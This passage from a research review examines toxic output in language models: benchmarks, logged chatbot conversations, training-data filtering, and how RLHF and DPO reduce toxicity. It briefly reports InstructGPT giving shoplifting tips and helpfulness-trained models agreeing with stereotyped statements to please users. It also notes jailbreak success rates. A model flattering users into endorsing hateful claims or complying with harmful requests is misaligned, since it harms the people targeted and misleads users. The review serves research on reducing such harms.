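They also looked at the most toxic continuation of each low-toxicity prompt for a model with 8 billion parameters. Across prompts, the scores of these continuations varied almost uniformly from 0 to 1. Their average was therefore about 0.5, and about half were above 0.5, which is very close to what Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-3. Du and colleagues point out that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for a real application.

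The evidence on model size is more mixed. In the GLaM family, toxicity hardly changed between 130 million and 1.2 trillion parameters, apart from one small model whose results were erratic. Gehman and colleagues found that small and medium GPT-2 had the same toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts, 0.47.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of size better by testing Pythia, a family of base models of different sizes trained on the same data. Average toxicity rose with size from the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to models of about 2.8 billion, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that toxic text is a rare pattern in the training data and that very small models fail to learn it. That would also explain why Du and colleagues, who tested mostly larger models, saw no trend, but not why toxicity was also flat among their smallest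 models. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, size and toxicity were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of only 0.015.

Prompt toxicity predicted the toxicity of the continuation far better, with a correlation of 0.65 for base models and 0.44 to 0.49 for models further trained on instructions or preferences.

### Other languages

RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English. Jain and colleagues built a larger collection, called PolygloToxicityPrompts, with 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. They made the prompts by cutting whole documents in half instead of single sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. Most come directly from the web, but the researchers couldn't find enough toxic text in nine of the languages, so they added machine translations, which make up about 17% of the collection. Toxic text was scarce partly because the builders of one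 source had already removed pages containing words on a blocklist.

Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, drew 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt, and mainly reported the average toxicity score. Among the multilingual models, toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech. They conclude that models are more toxic in languages with less training data. The evidence is fairly strong for Bloomz-7b1, an open multilingual model, because the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose from 34% in the best-resourced languages to 42% in the least-resourced. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share barely rose, from 26% to 27%, and the average score rose only from 0.197 to 0.216.

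Some of the gap between languages may come from the scoring rather than from how the models behave. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a test in which researchers translated the same harmless English prompts into other languages and scored the translations with Perspective. Some languages consistently had more prompts above the toxicity threshold than others. Either the translations had added toxicity or Perspective scored the languages differently, as it did with German tweets.

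RTP-LX handles translation more carefully. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), professionals either translated its roughly 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote them to draw out insults specific to a culture. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on both RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts for Llama 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. On RTP-LX, the model's attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a reply counted as harmful, was 2.3% in English, 3.5% in Italian and 3.9% in German. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, it was 4.8% in English, 5.8% in German and 8.4% in Italian. The order of Italian and German reverses between the two collections, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the language.

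### Newer chat models

Chat models now get extensive training to avoid abusive language, while the models behind the 2020 figures had no such training. A fair comparison would run the 2020 procedure on both kinds of model and score the output with the same version of Perspective, because its scores for identical text fell between 2020 and 2023. The newer studies each change that procedure in some way.

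In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) used Perspective to score the output of seven small open models on prompts from DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22 and a toxicity probability of 2.6% after non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.56 and 63% after toxic ones. GPT-3's toxicity probabilities were 50% and 87%, so chat training may nearly eliminate toxic replies to harmless prompts but do much less when the prompt is already offensive.

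That conclusion may well be right, but the numbers support it only weakly. Zhang and colleagues define toxicity probability as the average score across outputs, not the share of prompts with at least one toxic output. Their table doesn't fit this definition. After toxic prompts, it gives the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, but an average score can't be higher than the maximum. They may instead have counted a share of prompts or outputs, as Gehman and colleagues did. Even if they did, the prompts and the version of Perspective differ from those used in 2020. The base model is the better comparison, because both versions were tested with the same prompts and scorer. After non-toxic prompts, the base model had a toxicity probability of 20%, and the chat version had one of 2.6%.

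Other studies of chat models report very different levels of toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test in which between 34% and 40% of the replies from four small Llama and Qwen chat models counted as toxic. The prompts came from ToxiGen, the collection of mostly slur-free statements about minority groups. In *HALF* (2025), which tested chatbots on subjects such as American actors, sewing occupations and Islam, the average toxicity score was 0.00101 for Claude 4 and 0.00121 for GPT-4.1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.00120, about the same as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest toxic share in the ToxiGen test, at 39.5%. The prompts probably explain much more of this difference than the models do.

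An average score limits how often rare failures can happen, though it doesn't give their exact rate. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average is 0.00101, at most 0.2% of replies can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average higher. With 25 tries per prompt, the toxicity probability could be at most about 5%, compared with 50% for GPT-3 after non-toxic prompts in 2020. This comparison doesn't measure how much models have improved, because questions about actors are much easier than half-finished sentences from Reddit links. But on bland subjects, leading chat models of 2025 very rarely produced anything their scorer rated as toxic.

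### Logged conversations

Chatbot users ask questions, paste in documents and request stories, and hardly any ask the chatbot to finish half a sentence from a web page. One could therefore object that RealToxicityPrompts measures how well a model imitates the web, which is what a base model learns to do, rather than how it responds to users.

Jain and colleagues tested this by giving the same models prompts from their own collection and translated user messages from WildChat, a public archive of ChatGPT conversations. The user messages led to less toxic output, which gives the objection some support. But the two sets differ in length and subject as well as format, so the use of unfinished sentences and documents may not fully explain the difference.

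WildChat also contains the replies that users received. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 to users who let them publish the chats. They collected about a million conversations and ran two toxicity detectors on them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5.2% of the chatbot's replies and Detoxify flagged 3.9%, but only 2.5% were flagged by both. The researchers read some of the messages that only one detector had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so each detector probably missed many toxic messages.

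Most of the material behind those rates, which look high for models with safety training, was sexual and not abusive. In OpenAI's categories, sexual content accounted for 5.93% of WildChat's messages, harassment for 0.70% and hate for 0.14%. Under the usual definition of toxicity, an explicit story a user requested isn't toxic unless it is also demeaning or hostile. Some users had also pasted in jailbreak prompts from the internet, so not all of the flagged replies answered ordinary requests.

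WildChat's users were not typical either. The service required no account, and its link circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. In April and May 2023 the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' messages, but the chatbot's rate fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June.

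Newer logs cover more companies. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links, up to October 2025. They used the same two detectors, with these results for the chatbots' replies:

| Service | Flagged by Detoxify | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
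| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All services | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The table can't be used to rank the models. Claude has the highest rate under one detector and the third lowest under the other, and its figures come from only 946 conversations. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, but these came from only 4.8% of its conversations, so a few dozen long conversations probably contain most of them. People also use the services for different things. Perplexity is mainly a search tool, and its users rarely ask for fiction or role-play.

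The overall rates of 1.6% and 3.2% are close to the 2.6% minimum for GPT-2, but differences in measurement make the newer figures larger, so models may have improved since 2020. The GPT-2 figure covers abusive language in 20-token fragments, while the ShareChat figures cover replies that average more than 1,000 tokens and also count sexual content. Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic when Detoxify gave it a score above 0.1, whereas Gehman and colleagues required 0.5 from Perspective. However, people choose which conversations to share and probably leave out many that would embarrass them, which would lower the ShareChat rates.

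As with the half-sentences, real conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 in all five services. This doesn't necessarily mean that rudeness provokes rudeness, since a user who pastes in an abusive email and asks for a translation will get abusive text back if the translation is accurate.

Perspective performs badly on chat logs, so running it on them would not make them comparable with the 2020 results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled about 10,000 opening messages sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and found 7.1% of them toxic. With a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages in their test set. Many of the toxic messages were polite requests for offensive material, with few of the insults and swearwords that make toxic online comments easy to detect. Lin and colleagues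 tested Perspective only on users' messages, not on replies, but it would be just as likely to miss a polite reply that grants such a request.

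## What the training data contributes

Base models reproduce the abuse in their training text because pretraining teaches them to predict offensive words in the same way as any others. It adjusts the model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a forum post reads "My brother is a total idiot" and the model gave "idiot" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6. Raising the probability to 0.25 would lower the loss to 1.4.

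Suppose a share q of writers finish a certain sentence with an insult, and the model gives insults a total probability of p at that point. Its average loss for guessing whether an insult comes next is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. A perfect predictor would therefore insult people exactly as often as the writers did. If q is 4%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 25 continuations contains an insult, so a model that perfectly imitated fairly civil writers would still do badly on RealToxicityPrompts.

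### GPT-2's web corpus

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score the toxicity of GPT-2's training corpus, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and of a public replica called OpenWebText. In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3% of documents (roughly 340,000) scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in the replica. The higher share in GPT-2's corpus is surprising because OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep out offensive Reddit forums.

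GPT-2's corpus doesn't record where its documents came from, but the replica does, so the researchers looked for documents that appear in both. They found at least 2.3 million. At least 272,000 of these came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability. At least 63,000 had been shared on forums that Reddit banned or quarantined (restricted access to), including 40,000 on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. The true totals are probably higher, because the matched documents make up less than a third of the corpus.

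The forum figures count pages that members linked to, not members' own posts, and many of those pages may have been ordinary news stories. On average, though, pages shared on these forums were substantially more toxic than other pages. Less reliable news sites also tended to have a larger share of toxic articles (the correlation between reliability and toxicity was −0.35).

Books can also be a source of toxic language. GPT-1 was trained on about 7,000 books, and without a prompt it produced more toxic text than GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the language in the books may explain this.

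### Training GPT-2 on cleaner or more toxic text

To test whether the training text was responsible, Gehman and colleagues further trained two copies of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on about 150,000 documents each from the replica. One copy was trained on some of the least toxic documents, with an average score of 0.02, and the other on some of the most toxic, with an average of 0.59.

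They also tried four other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

- **Labels:** train further on documents marked "toxic" or "non-toxic", then put the "non-toxic" label before each prompt.
- **Vocabulary shift:** raise the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text.
- **Word list:** set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero.
- **PPLM:** use a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's internal vectors as it writes.

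The table gives the toxicity probability for each method.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Labels | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word list | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
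| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that training text affects toxicity, since the two retrained copies differed only in the text they received. Retraining on non-toxic text only slightly reduced GPT-2's ability to predict web text. But the model still produced something toxic after 59% of toxic prompts. It was retrained on only about 2% as many documents as its original corpus contained, so it isn't surprising that this didn't erase what it had learned.

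PPLM has the lowest figures, but Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, instead of the usual 25, because it was so slow. If every non-toxic prompt were equally likely to lead to a toxic continuation, PPLM's figure of 0.17 for those prompts would rise to 0.37 with 25 continuations, so it may not have done better than further training.

### Why the word list did so little

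Banning words reduced the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. One likely reason is that the banned words' probability goes to the remaining words. For example, after "The new manager is nothing but a", a model might give listed swearwords a total probability of 0.10 and unlisted insults such as "liar" and "coward" 0.30. Banning the swearwords raises the unlisted insults to 0.33, so the chance of an insult falls only from 0.40 to 0.33. A threat or a demeaning remark may also contain no listed words. And with 25 continuations per prompt, a small reduction in each one's risk barely lowers the chance that at least one is toxic.

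Removing pages that contain listed words from the training data doesn't seem to work much better. C4, a large web corpus, was filtered this way, and only 0.6% of its documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus. Yet *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 0.44 after non-toxic prompts, close to GPT-2's 0.48. Without a prompt, the difference was larger, with 0.16 for the C4 model and 0.33 for GPT-2. The comparison is rough, since the C4 model had 1.4 billion parameters, over ten times as many as GPT-2.

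### Filtering the corpus and its costs

Welbl and colleagues then filtered C4 more strictly, using Perspective to remove every document above a chosen toxicity score, and trained a new model on the rest.

| Highest score allowed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
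| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Filtering made the output less toxic, and human raters agreed. The mildest filter seems to offer the best tradeoff, because it removed only 15% of the documents but achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity after non-toxic prompts.

The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text only about as well as a model a third its size trained on unfiltered data. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, which is more or less the filter's purpose, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones.

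The loss also rose unevenly across groups. It rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model had predicted better than text about European Americans before filtering. The likely cause is Perspective's bias against some dialects and identity terms.

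In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage from methods that don't filter the pretraining corpus. They applied further training, PPLM and other methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Human raters found that the treated models also wrote worse continuations of tweets in African American English and often changed the subject.

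Both studies used small models from before the chatbot era. It is hard to tell how far the problem persists, partly because developers now disclose less about their filters, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveyed 55 technical reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does mention filtering. Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal information from its pretraining data and plan to add detectors for individual harms.

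Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on recent web text that mentioned people by name. A word list like the one used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Perspective, a toxicity filter, removed only 0.11% to 0.13% in every group they studied. Quality filters, which select pages resembling "high-quality" text, removed far more, up to 45%, and affected men more than women.

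A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports a more alarming figure: human annotators would keep 88.5% of the content that pretraining filters flag. But the annotators were two linguistics students, and the 500 sentences they read deliberately included many on which automated systems disagreed. The false alarm rate on ordinary web text could be considerably lower.

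### The case for keeping some toxic text

Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering reduced both a model's tendency to write toxic text and its ability to identify it. This is a problem if developers want the model to moderate comments or detect when its own reply is offensive.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that some toxic training data can make the final model less toxic. They reason that a network has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so rare concepts get mixed with unrelated ones. A model trained on plenty of abusive text should represent abuse more distinctly, which would let later training suppress it without affecting much else.

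To test this, the researchers trained several versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version received the same roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, plus text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which shifts the network's internal vectors away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

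| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 (2.60) | 46.1 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 (2.62) | 24.8 (2.62) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 (2.68) | 25.8 (2.71) |
| DPO | 29.7 (2.71) | 13.0 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 24.8 (2.63) | 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20.4 (2.72) | 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13.3 (2.88) | 7.1 (3.23) |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was much more toxic than the clean model, but after any one of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, depending on the treatment.

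The DPO result is the most impressive, because the 4chan model ended up with less than half the toxicity of the clean one at almost the same loss. The steering results are weaker than they look, because part of the 4chan model's apparent advantage on these prompts comes from steering that damaged it more. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. On ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic in the same comparison, at 8.2 against 19.8 for the clean model.

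Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests rather than whether it uses offensive language. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model. The difference, 15 requests out of 200, could easily be chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

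The experiment doesn't show that ordinary filtering backfires. A mixture with 10% 4chan is far more abusive than the web text in GPT-2's corpus. The "clean" model was trained on about a tenth less text overall, and that text still included the small amount of toxic material left in C4. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment.

### Later experiments

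Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on a larger model. The closest support comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus. Each model then received safety training and was fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems before being tested on harmful requests. The model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of these requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

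They got better results by having a language model rewrite harmful pages with explanations of the harm, which lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons based on the worst pages lowered it to 20.0%. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again found that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The two teams overlap and used the same rewritten data, so this is not independent confirmation. The better models in the follow-up also learned from rewritten harmful pages, so it supports teaching models about harmful subjects more than it supports training them on raw abuse.

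Rewriting training data also seems to reduce offensive language. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic passages in a corpus while keeping their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten corpus were substantially less toxic but wrote slightly worse.

The evidence for filtering is stronger for removing dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering kept such knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put it back. The method of filtering matters too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens about a subject from the training data made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on that subject. When whole documents were removed instead, models were harder to train to recognize when to refuse, and they refused harmless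 requests.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Instructions for making a weapon contain specific facts that a model may be unable to work out if they are missing from its training data. An insult needs only ordinary words and a rough idea of what hurts people, which a model can learn from novels and news reports that no sensible developer would filter out.

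## What RLHF optimises and how much toxicity it removes

A pretrained model insults people roughly as often as the writers it learned from. RLHF makes the replies that people prefer more likely. How much toxicity this removes depends on how strongly the raters (now often AI models) mark down toxic replies, and on what the prompt asks for. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was no less toxic than GPT-3 unless the prompt told it to be polite, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

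### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, mostly generated by the fine-tuned model. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer is ranked above the other.

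The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). It rests on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If two replies have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If a civil reply has a reward of 1.5 and an insulting one has −0.5, the gap of 2 means an 88% chance that a person prefers the civil reply. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these chances. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made.

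The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they hadn't been trained on about 70% of the time. The reward combines everything the contractors cared about into one number, so an accurate but rude reply can score higher than a polite but inaccurate one.

### Reward minus a penalty

In the last step, the language model writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step, the goal is to maximise

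E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of π's replies. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. For a single prompt it is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where the sum covers every possible reply. It is zero if both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π shifts probability to replies that the reference model would rarely write. The number λ, which many papers call β, sets the size of the penalty.

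Without the penalty, the ideal model would always give the reply with the highest reward. That reply could easily be bad, because the reward model learned from text much like the reference model's and its scores for unusual text are unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues got poor results with penalty weights of λ = 0 and λ = 2, and the best results with values of about 0.01 to 0.02. They also added a third term to the objective that kept the model good at predicting ordinary pretraining text, because without this term the model lost some of its other skills.

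### What the ideal model would do

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. To check the solution, rearrange it to express the reward in terms of π* and put that into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

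λ ln Z(x) − λ KL(π || π*)

Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π || π*) is zero, which means π equals π*.

So the ideal model reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. Suppose every civil reply to a prompt has a reward 2 higher than every toxic one, and λ is 0.5. The odds of a toxic reply then fall by a factor of exp(2 / 0.5), or about 55. If the reference model writes a toxic reply 3% of the time, the ideal model does so about 0.06% of the time. The chance of getting at least one toxic reply in 25 tries falls from 53% to 1.4%.

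Suppose another prompt, such as the first half of an abusive sentence, makes toxic replies 20 times as likely as non-toxic ones under the reference model. The same reward gap divides those odds by 55, but about 27% of replies are still toxic. A prompt can therefore undo most of the benefit without affecting the reward.

This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward gap is the same for both prompts. Real training may fall well short of the optimum. InstructGPT's λ was about 0.02, so with a reward gap of 2 the formula would divide the odds of toxicity by e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number. Toxicity would effectively disappear, but Ouyang and colleagues still measured some. The gap can also shrink or reverse when a user asks for something offensive, because raters may prefer the reply that follows the request. With λ = 0.5 and a gap of 1 in favour of the toxic reply, training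 would multiply the odds of toxicity by 7.4.

### DPO

PPO requires a separate reward model and a constant supply of new replies to score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it involves every possible reply. But the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of replies. If y_w is the reply that people preferred and y_l is the one they rejected, the loss for a pair is

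−ln σ(λ ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − λ ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The language model's own probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, take the place of the reward.

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a civil reply and cuts the probability of the insulting alternative to a quarter of its initial value, the loss falls to 0.30 with λ = 0.5. DPO makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

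DPO has the same ideal result as RLHF if the preference formula is correct and the pairs contain enough information. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO uses scores for replies the model writes during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, but they didn't test toxicity. DPO makes an insult less likely without necessarily removing the model's ability to write it.

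### InstructGPT and the wording of the request

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity on 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to cover the whole range from harmless to toxic. The models completed each opening with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, or with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective score for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

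| Instruction | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, RLHF made no difference. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's. The paper's headline figure is about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Human raters judged completions of 1,729 of the openings and found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it.

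The preference step may have contributed very little to this improvement, since the model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.199. But raters liked that model's completions least and often found them a poor fit for the opening. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate, which would by itself keep the toxicity score low.

The results make more sense given that the researchers had contractors put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT became better at following instructions, whether to be polite or offensive. When instructed to be offensive, the 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, almost twice that of the GPT-3 model of the same size.

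The same priority on helpfulness led InstructGPT to comply with harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues chose an example in which they asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 only continued with more questions. They say that the same method could train a model to refuse, and that they planned to try this. Because its raters favoured helpfulness, InstructGPT provides little evidence of how civil RLHF could make a model if raters consistently penalised abuse.

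### Prompting and context distillation

A long prompt can also reduce toxicity, without any human comparisons. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. They put this prompt in front of the user's text and tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

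They also tried context distillation, which builds the effect of the prompt into the weights. They recorded the largest model's next-token probabilities with the prompt, then trained models of every size to give similar probabilities without it. Prompting changes x in the RLHF objective and distillation changes the model, but neither involves a reward.

Askell and colleagues used Detoxify rather than Perspective to score 25 continuations for each of 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The two tools' scores for the openings had a correlation of 0.83. Without either treatment, average toxicity rose steadily with model size, and both treatments lowered it. On toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became much larger at around 12 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models are better at picking up a style from examples.

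Part of the reduction may come from the request for "non-toxic" text. The untreated models received only the opening of a sentence, while the prompted and distilled models received it in a conversation where a user asked for help finishing the sentence with something "non-toxic". The experiment can't separate the effect of this request from that of the 14 conversations or the distillation. A one-line instruction to be respectful had little effect on GPT-3, so the request alone might not have been enough, but GPT-3 is a different model.

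The conversation format also skewed the toxicity scores. After completing a sentence, the treated models tended to add an imaginary user's reply, such as a cheerful thank-you. These replies lowered the toxicity score by more than the treatments did, so the researchers blocked the tokens that start a user's turn.

### Preference data with toxic replies in it

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested each stage of RLHF on four small models: three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B. The training data was a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies in about 100,000 pairs, then applied either PPO or DPO.

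Expected maximum toxicity, measured over five continuations per prompt instead of the usual 25, rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same for toxic and non-toxic openings, and for system prompts that told the model to follow human morals or to be rude.

The training data may explain this. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones above 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies therefore taught the models to imitate some toxic text. PPO and DPO then discouraged toxic text only weakly, because the chosen replies were not much less toxic than the rejected ones. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju didn't repeat the training with the toxic replies removed, which would have tested this explanation directly.

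The training did change the models. When the researchers asked them whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people, the share of "yes" answers rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mostly after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with users. A toxicity score may well miss this harm, because a model can endorse a hateful statement in polite language.

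### Why the three studies differ

Askell and colleagues report a clear reduction in toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues report one only when the models were given an instruction to be polite, and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju report essentially none. These results are compatible because the studies tested different treatments against different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same instructions, while Askell and colleagues compared models asked to be non-toxic with models that were not. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also kept the instructions the same before and after training, but the responses their raters preferred included a fair amount of toxic text.

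The studies also measured toxicity differently. Ouyang and colleagues took one output per prompt at temperature 0, so they saw only each model's most likely output. If RLHF cut the chance of an insult from 3% to 0.06%, this test would probably show no change, since the most likely output would be civil both times. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju looked at the worst of five outputs, which detects rare insults better but is noisier.

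The choice of measure can reverse a result. Askell and colleagues mainly reported average toxicity, but they also calculated expected maximum toxicity. On toxic openings, their treatments lowered this figure for larger models but raised it for smaller ones.

### Newer models

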